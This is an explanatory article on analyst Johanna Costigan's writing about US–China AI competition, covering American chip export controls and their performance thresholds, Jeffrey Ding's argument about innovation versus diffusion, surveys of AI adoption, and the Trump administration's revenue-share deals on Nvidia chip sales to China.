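# Johanna Costigan on US–China AI competition and chip export controls

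## Who Johanna Costigan is and how the chip controls began

Johanna M. Costigan is a writer, researcher and editor who covers Chinese technology policy. She writes about how strong China really is in artificial intelligence, what American limits on chip sales have done, and whether it helps to call the rivalry between the two countries a race. According to her biography at DigiChina, she majored in Written Arts and East Asian Studies at Bard College, studied in Qingdao and at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and then earned a master's degree in Contemporary Chinese Studies at Oxford. Her master's dissertation was about how Chinese social media users discuss their country's part in the Second World War. She speaks and reads Mandarin.

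She is editor-at-large and former managing editor of DigiChina, a Stanford project. Since 2017, DigiChina has published translations of Chinese laws and policy papers on data, AI and technological independence, with commentary. ChinaFile lists her as a former junior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis. She was also a senior editor at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, where she helped analysts with research on politics, the economy, technology and energy. MacroPolo has since stopped publishing. Her articles have appeared in WIRED, MIT Technology Review, Foreign Policy, Rest of World and Forbes, among others. Her newsletter, The Long Game, covers Chinese technology, science and history.

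Judging by the titles and subtitles of her newsletter posts, Costigan works from regulations, court cases and the Communist Party's account of the past. In *The Long Game*, she has written about Hangzhou's courts, which "are trying to keep generative AI in line", and about draft Chinese rules on "anthropomorphic" AI services, on the day Beijing released them. Another post is titled "Xi's Military Parade Really Was About History". Her biographies present her as a writer and editor, not a technical expert, and list no engineering degree or chip-industry job. She can read what Chinese officials and judges write in the original, which many participants in the American debate cannot, but readers need other sources on what a given processor can do or how many of them a Chinese factory can make.

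### Why AI depends on a handful of firms

Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, over and over, an enormous number of times. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend, does many of these calculations at once, but one chip is far too slow to train a large model. Developers wire thousands together, and the chips have to keep exchanging partial results. If the links between them are slow, fast processors sit idle. A developer's compute (the computing power available for training and running models) therefore depends on both how fast each chip calculates and how quickly it can pass data to other chips.

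Such chips are very hard to make. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a legal survey from the American Society of International Law, describes the process. A factory coats a thin wafer of silicon, projects a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light and etches the pattern to form billions of switches called transistors. This can take two months and thousands of steps. The factory costs billions of dollars, and a single machine can cost more than a hundred million. For the most advanced chips, only a handful of firms in the world write the design software, design the chips, build the machines or run the factories.

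The United States made only 12 percent of the world's chips when the survey appeared, and none of the most advanced. Its power lay in the other stages. Nvidia and its American rival AMD designed the leading AI chips, and by one estimate Nvidia alone had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. American firms also dominated design software, and every advanced factory depended on some American machines. Washington still needed help from the Dutch and Japanese governments, because ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan were also important suppliers of machines.

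### The rule of 7 October 2022

Export controls are government rules that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the chip controls, had used export controls against particular Chinese organisations for years. In 2015, for instance, the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university. The university got those processors through shell companies and kept building supercomputers with them, according to *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

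In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped trying to separate military buyers in China from civilian ones. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to anyone in China, and told applicants to expect refusal in most cases. BIS's stated aim was to restrict China's access to advanced computing "for its military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", and for intelligence and surveillance. It argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which opens civilian technology to the armed forces, had made it harder to tell what a buyer would do with a chip.

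Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason three weeks earlier. He said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but for advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". That goal covers a whole industry and has no obvious stopping point, while keeping chips out of weapons laboratories is a more limited aim. Much of the later argument about whether the controls "worked" depends on which of the two a person has in mind.

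The rule went well beyond finished chips. Critics had already pointed out that a ban on Nvidia's sales alone would hand its Chinese customers, and their money, to Chinese chip designers. CSIS accepted the reasoning but thought the full package answered it, because BIS had closed off four things together:

- AI chips themselves.
- The American software that engineers use to design such chips.
- The machines that make advanced chips.
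- The American components a Chinese firm would need to build those machines for itself.

The limits on machinery for ordinary processors began at roughly the 16-nanometre generation of manufacturing, which Intel had reached in similar form in 2014 and China's best factory only in 2022. BIS also claimed authority over many goods made entirely abroad if the maker had used American software or equipment, so a factory in Taiwan could not simply produce the forbidden chips for a Chinese designer. CSIS described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill". That is much stronger than anything BIS wrote, but it fits the attempt to force a working Chinese production line back to older technology.

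### How the A100 failed the test and the H800 passed

BIS set thresholds for a chip's computing power and connection speed. A chip had to reach both before a sale to China needed a licence.

The calculation limit was a score of 4,800. A chip's score is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers it uses. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length puts different designs on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The connection limit was 600 gigabytes a second, counting traffic to and from other chips together.

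Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was over the line on both counts, though barely. Nvidia's data sheet gives 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia chips, carries exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the chip needed a licence. Its much faster successor, the H100, needed one too.

Nvidia then made a version of the H100 for China, the H800, with a slower link between chips. The H800 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. (Nvidia advertises double that, but the higher figure relies on a shortcut for data full of zeros, which BIS does not count.) Its score is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, more than three times the limit. But its NVLink runs at 400 gigabytes a second. Adding the 128 from its ordinary connection to the rest of the computer gives 528, which is under the limit of 600, so the sale was legal.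 China could buy a chip with three times the A100's score for 8-bit work, but with a slower connection. Engineers can partly work around the slower connection by arranging the training so that chips exchange less data.

### The October 2023 update

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the limit on connection speed, so the H800's score of 15,800 was enough to bring it under the controls. The threshold of 4,800 was already in the 2022 rule, as was the method of calculating the score by multiplying operations by bit length, which BIS renamed "total processing performance" in 2023.

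In 2023 BIS added a density test to prevent a workaround that nobody had needed while the H800 was on sale. A buyer who could not get a chip with a score of 4,800 could have bought three with a score of 1,600 instead. Lowering the limit to 1,600 would also have restricted old data-centre chips and gaming chips that officials did not want to control, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. BIS instead divided the score by the chip's area in square millimetres, as a rough measure of how modern the chip is. For example, if two chips both score 2,000, one with an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and needs a licence, while one with an area of 800 has a density of 2.5 and does not.

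Chips designed or marketed for data centres fell into two tiers. Sellers needed a full licence for chips with a score of at least 4,800, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. For chips in the lower tier, they had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer. This tier covered chips with a density below 5.92 that had either a score of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

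Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, falls below all of these thresholds. Its reported speed is 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives a score of 2,368, 32 points below the notification band. A chip can also fall into the band because of its density, for which the threshold was 3.2. The H20 uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with much of its calculating power disabled. BIS counts the whole area, so disabling parts of a modern chip lowers its density to a level typical of older chips. The H20's density is 2,368 divided by 814, or 2.9.

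| Chip | Score | NVLink speed (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Would have been free | Free |

The H20 was much weaker than the H800 for training, with about 15 percent of its score. But BIS had stopped counting connection speed, so Nvidia restored the link to 900 gigabytes a second. Neither rule counted memory either, and the H20 can read from its memory faster than the standard H100. A chip running a finished model often spends more time fetching data than calculating, so the H20 was better at running models than its score suggests. It stayed on legal sale in China until April 2025, when the Trump administration changed its policy on the chip.

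In the 2023 update, BIS also extended the chip controls from China and Macau to 43 more countries, though it expected to approve most sales to those without an American arms embargo. It required licences for sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they were, having read reports of Chinese firms buying chips through such subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, still gave a military reason for the controls in the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023): "These controls maintain our clear focus on military applications". CSET noted at the time that the update left a gap. A Chinese company could no longer buy an H100 for its data centre in Germany, but it could still rent one over the internet from an American cloud provider.

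### Memory, machines and the AI Diffusion Rule

By late 2024 the concern had shifted from the chips China could buy to those it could make. A competitive AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Nearly all of it came from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron. Earlier rules let Chinese designers buy these stacks for their own processors, but BIS restricted them on 2 December 2024. It also added 24 types of chip-making equipment and three types of software to the controls. Another 140 organisations, including Chinese toolmakers and chip factories, went on its Entity List of firms that need special permission to receive American goods. The memory limits applied to stacks sold separately. Memory built into a processor fell under the rule for that processor, so the H20, which has 96 gigabytes, was unaffected.

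BIS published the broadest of the Biden-era controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, in mid-January 2025, days before the president left office. ("Diffusion" here means the spread of AI chips and models between countries, not within one economy.) The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country, with generous exceptions for the United States' 18 closest partners and continued refusal for China and other countries under an arms embargo. Most countries were in neither group and faced a national limit, which BIS set by default at a total score of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips with a score of about 15,800 each. Companies could get more capacity by meeting security requirements, and small orders did not count towards the limits. The rule also covered the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most powerful closed models, because a copied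 file would give China a model without the chips used to train it.

The rule was meant to keep China from getting around the controls through third countries, whether by smuggling chips from Southeast Asia or the Gulf or by renting capacity in large data centres there. It rationed chips to countries that had no quarrel with Washington, and Nvidia and several of the governments affected objected loudly. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

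## Measuring China's strength: inventing AI or putting it to use

How far the United States should go in restricting China depends partly on how strong China is, and two of Costigan's pieces seem to contradict each other on this. In 2023, ChinaFile published her interview with Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, under the headline "The U.S. May Be Overstating China's Technological Prowess". On 5 November 2025, she published a newsletter post titled "China Is Beating Trump In The Race To Deploy Real-World AI".

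Costigan makes few claims of her own in the interview, where she asks the questions and Ding assesses China's strength. Her short introduction is about American politics. She writes that US policymakers often bring up China's technological strength when they want votes, attention or enough support from both parties to pass a bill. Her examples include the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which funds clean energy. She calls "beating China" in science and technology "a key driver of U.S. governance".

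### Ding's argument in 2023

Ding distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, its ability to produce technology that is new to the world, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread new technology through its economy. He thinks most assessments of China look at innovation and neglect diffusion, partly because innovation data are easier to find. Plenty of organisations count patents, papers and research budgets, but finding out how many ordinary firms use a new technology takes much more work.

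Ding's historical example is the United States in the late 19th century. The best American students went to Germany to study, and other countries led in fields such as chemical engineering. A ranking by Nobel Prizes or research institutes would have underrated the United States, which was better at applying new methods across many industries and became the leading economic power. In a later essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, his main example is machine tools. American factories in almost every industry adopted them to make interchangeable parts, and he argues that this did more for growth than leading in electricity or chemicals would have.

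Ding expects AI to follow the same pattern because he considers it a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, finds uses in many industries and brings its full benefits only after those industries have changed to suit it. Electricity is the standard comparison. In *China vs. USA* (2026), a *South China Morning Post* interview, he says American productivity rose only about four decades after the first electric dynamo. If AI takes nearly that long, a six-month lead in releasing a new model matters little.

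Costigan then asked why technology wouldn't also spread quickly in China, where government and industry are close, since Ding credits American success partly to close ties between universities and business. Ding answered that the Chinese government is a bottleneck because its institutes do much of the research that companies would sponsor elsewhere. He added that American law makes it easier to turn university research into a start-up. As evidence, he said that few Chinese AI papers have authors from both a university and a company. According to his later essay, the United States produced more than twice as many of these papers as China from 2015 to 2019.

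Joint papers are only indirect evidence, since a factory can buy useful software without writing a paper with a professor. The essay has some better evidence. In 2018, more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over double the Chinese rate, and many small firms would get access to AI through the cloud. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their work. By Ding's account, China also had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States. These figures support his claim about China's starting point, but several are older than ChatGPT.

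Ding also thinks that overestimating China is dangerous. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute had reported that China led the United States in 37 of 44 technologies. Ding objected that the institute had measured only innovation, and he doubted the result even as a measure of that. His journal paper *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), which prompted the interview, argues for giving diffusion more weight. In the interview, he compared inflated estimates of China to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American fears of a nonexistent Soviet lead resulted in wasted money and an arms race. He said that exaggerating the Chinese threat could lead Washington into reckless attempts at containment that hurt both countries. He added that some officials probably know the estimates are too high but find them useful for winning support.

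That last suspicion fits Costigan's introduction, though Ding names no officials. His warning also applies to underrating China, which can lead a government into serious mistakes. He is arguing for better measurement, which could show that China is stronger than he thought.

### Sullivan's "narrow" controls

Costigan also quoted Jake Sullivan and others in the Biden administration, who described the chip controls as "narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance", and asked Ding what he made of that description.

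Ding questioned the idea of military power behind the controls but did not say whether they were narrow. He thought the administration worried too much about keeping a lead in innovation, as if the main danger were China building the "biggest and baddest autonomous weapon" with the most data and computing power. He drew on the history of electricity in armed forces to argue that AI will change the military balance over decades, as it spreads through logistics, codebreaking, targeting and intelligence. He therefore thought a large supply of AI engineers would help the United States more than a lead in the largest systems.

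This is a good reply to Sullivan's other stated goal, keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. It works less well against the controls themselves, because armies and companies need chips to run AI as well as to invent it. A shortage of compute can therefore also slow the diffusion Ding cares about.

### The post of November 2025

The subtitle of Costigan's newsletter post is "America gets one busy CEO; China gets a five-year plan." Going by the title and subtitle alone, she puts China ahead in deployment and contrasts its national plan with one American CEO, whom she doesn't name there.

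China had a policy for deploying AI. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published the "AI+" plan, 34 days after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan*. The Chinese plan covers six areas, from scientific research to government, and aims to have AI applications in use across 90 percent of large parts of the economy within five years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In October the Communist Party's Central Committee called for more AI in industry, culture, public health and social governance. Its recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan included a call to advance the AI+ initiative "across the board", the state news agency Xinhua (2025) reported.

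When Costigan published her post, that five-year plan was still a set of recommendations, and China's legislature was due to adopt the plan in March 2026. Costigan and Graham Webster later edited DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on it. The plan's AI measures include more national computing hubs and cheaper computing for smaller firms, according to The Strategist's *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance*. If it works, cheaper computing would help with a weakness Ding had identified. But a target shows only what Beijing wants. Before the plan's adoption, Arcesati warned in *China's next five-year bet* that going all in on AI was "no guarantee of success".

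The Trump administration also had a plan, which identified slow adoption as the main bottleneck for AI. In his 2026 interview, Ding gave the administration some credit for this, but said it had done far more harm than good to America's long-run ability to spread AI. He compared its efforts to "treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out". By 2026, Ding and Costigan were both criticising Trump on deployment. But Ding was talking about damage to the United States, which could be real even if China were still behind.

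### Do the two pieces conflict?

The 2023 assessment was Ding's, so Costigan does not contradict herself. The two headlines can also both be true, since they are about different things. Ding asks whether a technology reaches small and medium-sized businesses in an inland province like Qinghai, or in Iowa, where he grew up. A country can deploy AI impressively in a few places without reaching businesses like these. He made this point about mobile payments and high-speed rail, which China rolled out on a huge scale while many of its businesses were slow to digitise.

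Chinese manufacturers also had much better and cheaper AI available in 2025 than when Ding spoke to Costigan. In 2023, the United States released 61 top-tier models and China released 15, according to Fudan University. By 2026, the performance gap between the two countries' best models had shrunk to about 2.7 percent. Many of the Chinese models are open, which means that anyone can download and adapt them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) points out that this makes them cheap to use in factories, logistics and robotics.

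The 2025 title uses the race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. Costigan has moved the contest from inventing AI to deploying it, but she still describes one side as "beating" the other. This seems at odds with her 2023 complaint about politicians who invoke China's strength for effect. Ding does something similar when he rejects the "innovation sprint" and asks Americans to run a "diffusion marathon" instead.

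### Does China lead in adoption?

By early 2026 many writers agreed with Costigan's title. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) says China "may already be years ahead" in deploying AI at scale, citing its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Campbell's *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* (2026) suggests that real-world adoption could decide the contest. Surveys give this view much weaker support. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three surveys and concludes that it is "unclear" whether China has any advantage in diffusion. China Innovation Watch compares another figure for China with an American one from the St. Louis Federal Reserve.

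| Source of figures | What they count | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| China Innovation Watch, late 2025 | People using generative AI (all ages in China, working-age adults in the US) | 42.8% | 54.6% |

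China does best in the oldest survey, which counted any use of generative AI by an organisation. Even in that survey, slightly more American organisations said they had fully implemented it. Microsoft estimates that AI use per person is much higher in the United States, but China's much larger population means it would still have about 150 million working-age users, compared with 58 million in the United States.

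China Innovation Watch concludes from the last row that China is "behind on penetration, not ahead". That may be wrong, because the Chinese percentage includes children and retired people and the American one does not. The Chinese figure represents 602 million people who had used generative AI in the previous six months. Microsoft's numbers imply a working-age population of about 977 million:

150.4 million ÷ 0.154 ≈ 977 million

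If 89 percent of the 602 million users were of working age, China's rate would be about 55 percent, the same as America's, and if fewer were, it would be lower. The 602 million figure is also four times Microsoft's 150 million, so the two figures can't be counts of the same thing.

The figures for companies are also uncertain. Ding's newsletter covered a Chinese article that put AI adoption among Chinese companies at no more than 15 percent, far below the 83 percent in the first row. The lower figure would have supported his argument, but he wrote in ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* that he could not confirm it. The Wire China notes that open models make adoption even harder to measure because users can download and adapt them. It also reported in early 2026 that adoption was lower in China than in the United States and that China's top models had fewer regular users.

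China's use of generative AI is rising very fast, whatever the exact level. The country had 602 million users in December 2025, up from 249 million a year earlier. This adoption looks faster than Ding's comparison with electricity would suggest. The comparison may still hold for productivity, since a firm may need years to reorganise its work around a chatbot, even though anyone can try one in a minute.

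The best evidence for Costigan's title is China's large stock of factory robots. China had about 2.03 million in operation in 2024 and the United States about 394,000, according to CSIS. The count exaggerates China's lead because China has far more factory workers, and many industrial robots repeat fixed movements without any modern AI. Still, the robots give Chinese firms a large base of equipment to which they can add AI. Chinese companies are also trying out AI agents in consumer products. ByteDance and ZTE have launched a phone with an assistant that operates apps for its owner, though Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that such phones have had trouble getting access to major apps like WeChat.

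China may well lead in robots and some other physical uses of AI, but the surveys do not show that it leads across the economy. CSIS also points out that some of America's success in diffusion comes from adopting Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service.

### The case for models and compute

Other analysts think the focus on adoption misses what matters most. *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, focuses on the most powerful models and the leading labs' ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In his 2026 interview, Ding says supporters of this view expect the contest to be over within a few years and the winner to gain a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage. If they are right,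 widespread adoption, which takes decades, will come too late to matter. Ding's historical cases can't settle this, because no earlier technology could do most intellectual work.

The United States has a large advantage in compute. Kyle Chan, a China technology analyst, told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years. Microsoft alone had spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan said that if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI, the United States would have the "decisive advantage".

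Diffusion also depends on customers with money to spend. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, argue that weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices will stop China from leading, even with models as good as DeepSeek's. Their argument suggests that a government plan will not be enough.

Compute limits deployment more directly, because every additional user takes up chips. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* reported that the Chinese company Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026, after its Kimi K3 model proved more popular than it had expected. Moonshot said it needed to save resources for existing customers.

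## Chip controls as bargaining material, and China's response

If the American chip controls work, they should cause shortages like Moonshot's. But since the summer of 2025, the Trump administration has also used the controls to bargain, allowing some chip exports in return for money or for calm in its trade dispute with Beijing.

On 16 August 2025 Costigan published a newsletter post called "Trump's Limitless Transactionalism", subtitled "Out with economic security, in with 'little deals!'" Judging only by the title and subtitle, she thinks Trump has replaced economic security with deal-making. Neither mentions chips, but she may well have been quoting Trump. Five days earlier, Fortune (2025) had quoted him saying "we negotiated a little deal" about sales of Nvidia's H20 to China.

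Her earlier writing on chips is more explicit. She joined a panel on the US–China "tech war" that The Diplomat (2022) hosted seven weeks after the October 2022 rule. In 2023 she and Aidan Powers-Riggs wrote an article for Rest of World, which the Asia Society excerpted as *The U.S. Shouldn't Make Its Semiconductor Policy All About China*. They called Biden's policy "maximalist" and argued that it overlooked Taiwan, whose factories made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes only chips that other companies design, so it loses business whenever Washington bars it from supplying one of them. In 2020 it had to drop Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, its second-largest customer, which provided up to 15 percent of its revenue.

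TSMC has since more than made up for that loss, largely by making AI chips for Nvidia and others. But Costigan sided with critics of the Biden controls on the cost to friendly countries.

### The H20 deal

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2023 limits. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. IFP, a Washington think tank that favoured restrictions, counted orders from Chinese companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. It also said Tencent was already running H20s at a site for training a large model, which probably broke an existing rule on supercomputers.

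ITIF (2025), a think tank that usually sides with the technology industry, agreed that China's armed forces shouldn't get advanced AI chips but thought the H20 ban went too far. It argued that chip companies pay for each new generation with what they earn on the last, and that the American market alone is too small to support this. It also argued that every sale Nvidia lost would be an opening for a Chinese rival.

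In July the administration changed its mind about the H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the chip's release to a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. China had restricted exports of the magnets that spring. On 11 August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. He said he had told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something", and had asked for 20 percent before Huang talked him down (OPB, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%*, 2025). The US and China extended their tariff truce by another 90 days the same day, according to ICAS (2025), a think tank on US–China relations.

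### What a share of the revenue does

CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* separates the argument over whether China should have the H20 from the argument over the payment, which people often conflated. If the chip is harmless, as Trump implied by calling it "obsolete", there was no security reason to hold it back in April. If it is dangerous, a payment to the US Treasury doesn't make it less so. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) makes the same point, calling the choice "either all-in or all-out", although it doubts that the H20 would do much for Chinese AI.

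The payment also changes what a licence decision costs the government. When BIS refused a licence before the deal, the company lost a sale and the Treasury lost nothing directly. With a revenue share, a refusal costs the Treasury money too. Had Chinese buyers taken all the H20s in IFP's count, the government's part would have been:

0.15 × $16 billion = $2.4 billion

That is very little compared with the federal budget. But it rises with the number and price of the chips, so the government earns most by approving large sales of good chips, the sales that worry security officials most. Chatham House feared that other companies would expect to buy their way out of controls, and that the White House could threaten to withhold licences to get what it wanted from firms. Transformer's *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* also raises a legal problem, since the US constitution bans taxes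 on exports.

The H20 earned the U.S. government almost nothing because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter ending in October 2025.

### From the H20 to the H200

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, this time for a 25 percent share. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. By the BIS formula both score about 15,800, against 2,368 for the H20:

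15,800 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 6.7

Just Security wrote that the White House presented this as a "compromise" because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) judged the H200 well suited to large-scale training and ahead of Huawei's chips in software and in connecting large clusters.

Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, describes two ways of setting the limit. Under the Biden-era "freeze-in-place" approach, the threshold stays fixed while American chips improve, so China falls further behind each year. Under a "sliding scale", Washington lets Nvidia sell better chips as Huawei's improve, so that Chinese customers never have reason to switch. The sliding scale is the best strategic case for the sales, and it rests on the view that Huawei's lack of customers is a security gain in itself.

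The H200 is a poor fit for that argument. A sliding scale would have justified exporting a chip only slightly better than what Huawei already sold. At a December 2025 briefing by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), one speaker said that none of the chips China planned to produce over the following two years would match the H200.

### Beijing's answer

Chinese regulators began pushing back before Trump announced the revenue share. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied this. Within weeks it had halted H20 production for China. CSIS's *U.S. Takes 10% Stake in Intel and Nvidia Halts H20 Production* discusses the halt together with Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency.

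The Chinese state was also paying for that drive through its third national chip fund, set up in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (Ruwitch, 2025) found the Chinese industry hurrying to end its dependence on Western technology even as Trump prepared to loosen the restrictions.

Most of these hopes rest on Huawei's Ascend chips. TSMC made the Ascend 910 in 2019, and Huawei turned to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC after Washington cut off its access to TSMC. IFP says that Huawei also stockpiled unfinished chips and high-bandwidth memory before the controls on them took effect. Ascend sales are therefore an unreliable guide to what Chinese factories can produce, at least until the stockpile runs out. Washington took Huawei seriously enough to warn in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could violate American export controls. *The U.S. is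 targeting Huawei's AI chips* (Lim, 2025) reported that it later softened the wording.

Chinese developers also rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia. This gave them compute without relying on Huawei or needing an import licence.

### The data-centre rule of November 2026

BIS restricted this renting in mid-November 2026, with a rule that took effect on the 19th. Sellers now need a licence for advanced AI chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those centres are. The rule closed a gap that CSET had pointed out in 2023. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* calls it BIS's biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term, and says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. BIS also added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of smuggling and made it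 harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

The rule came out days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and during a scandal about enforcement. Leaks had revealed Huang's relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium, reports followed that the Commerce Department had paused the investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. The department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List on 23 November.

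Nvidia's board forced Huang out and reinstated him 11 days later, citing "input from senior levels of the United States government". *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary first published in Fortune, puts the value of restricted chips that have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion. Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

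### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

The most direct evidence available suggests that chip controls do limit China's computing capacity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centres. It has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Electricity doesn't limit the site, because China has plenty of it.

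The AI developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas Nvidia chips entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Business Times article of November 2026. A company facing new restrictions may have reasons to exaggerate the damage, but it would be unlikely to expect such a delay if Huawei's chips were a ready substitute.

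Critics answer that Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones anyway. They most often cite the Chinese lab DeepSeek. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says that DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, caused "a reassessment of assumptions" about the competition. But DeepSeek trained the model underneath R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip that the 2022 rule allowed Nvidia to sell to China. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that clever engineering can make up for some missing compute and that the 2022 rule had a loophole, but we can learn little from it about what Chinese labs could do without American chips.

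DeepSeek's more recent use of Huawei's hardware is better evidence for the critics. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, published by the Chinese technology site TechNode in December 2026, reports that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for the lab's V4.1 Flash model. This is inference, or running a finished model for users. Training is harder to move to Huawei's chips because it depends on fast links between thousands of chips. But if Huawei's chips can take over inference, Chinese labs can save their Nvidia chips for training.

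### Do they speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics have a stronger case when they argue that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. Given the choice, most Chinese AI companies would buy Nvidia's chips, which are faster and come with software their engineers already know. A ban sends those customers to Huawei, which gains revenue and thousands of engineers who find its bugs and write code for its chips. Balbontin (2025), in *Backfire*, argues that Huawei is more innovative now than before Washington tried to restrict its supplies. Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, says the controls pushed China into building its own AI hardware. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, covers a report with a similar finding.

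However, China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. The Cipher Brief, which thinks the controls have "supercharged" the effort, also calls it decades old. When Washington offered the H20 again, Beijing told companies to avoid it, which suggests that selling chips to China is not enough to make it relax. By then Chinese buyers had seen the United States ban the chip in April and release it in July, and a supply that can stop at any time is almost as strong a reason to build an alternative as a ban. Bargaining over the controls may therefore push China to build its own chips, as strict controls do, without giving Washington all the benefits of strict controls.

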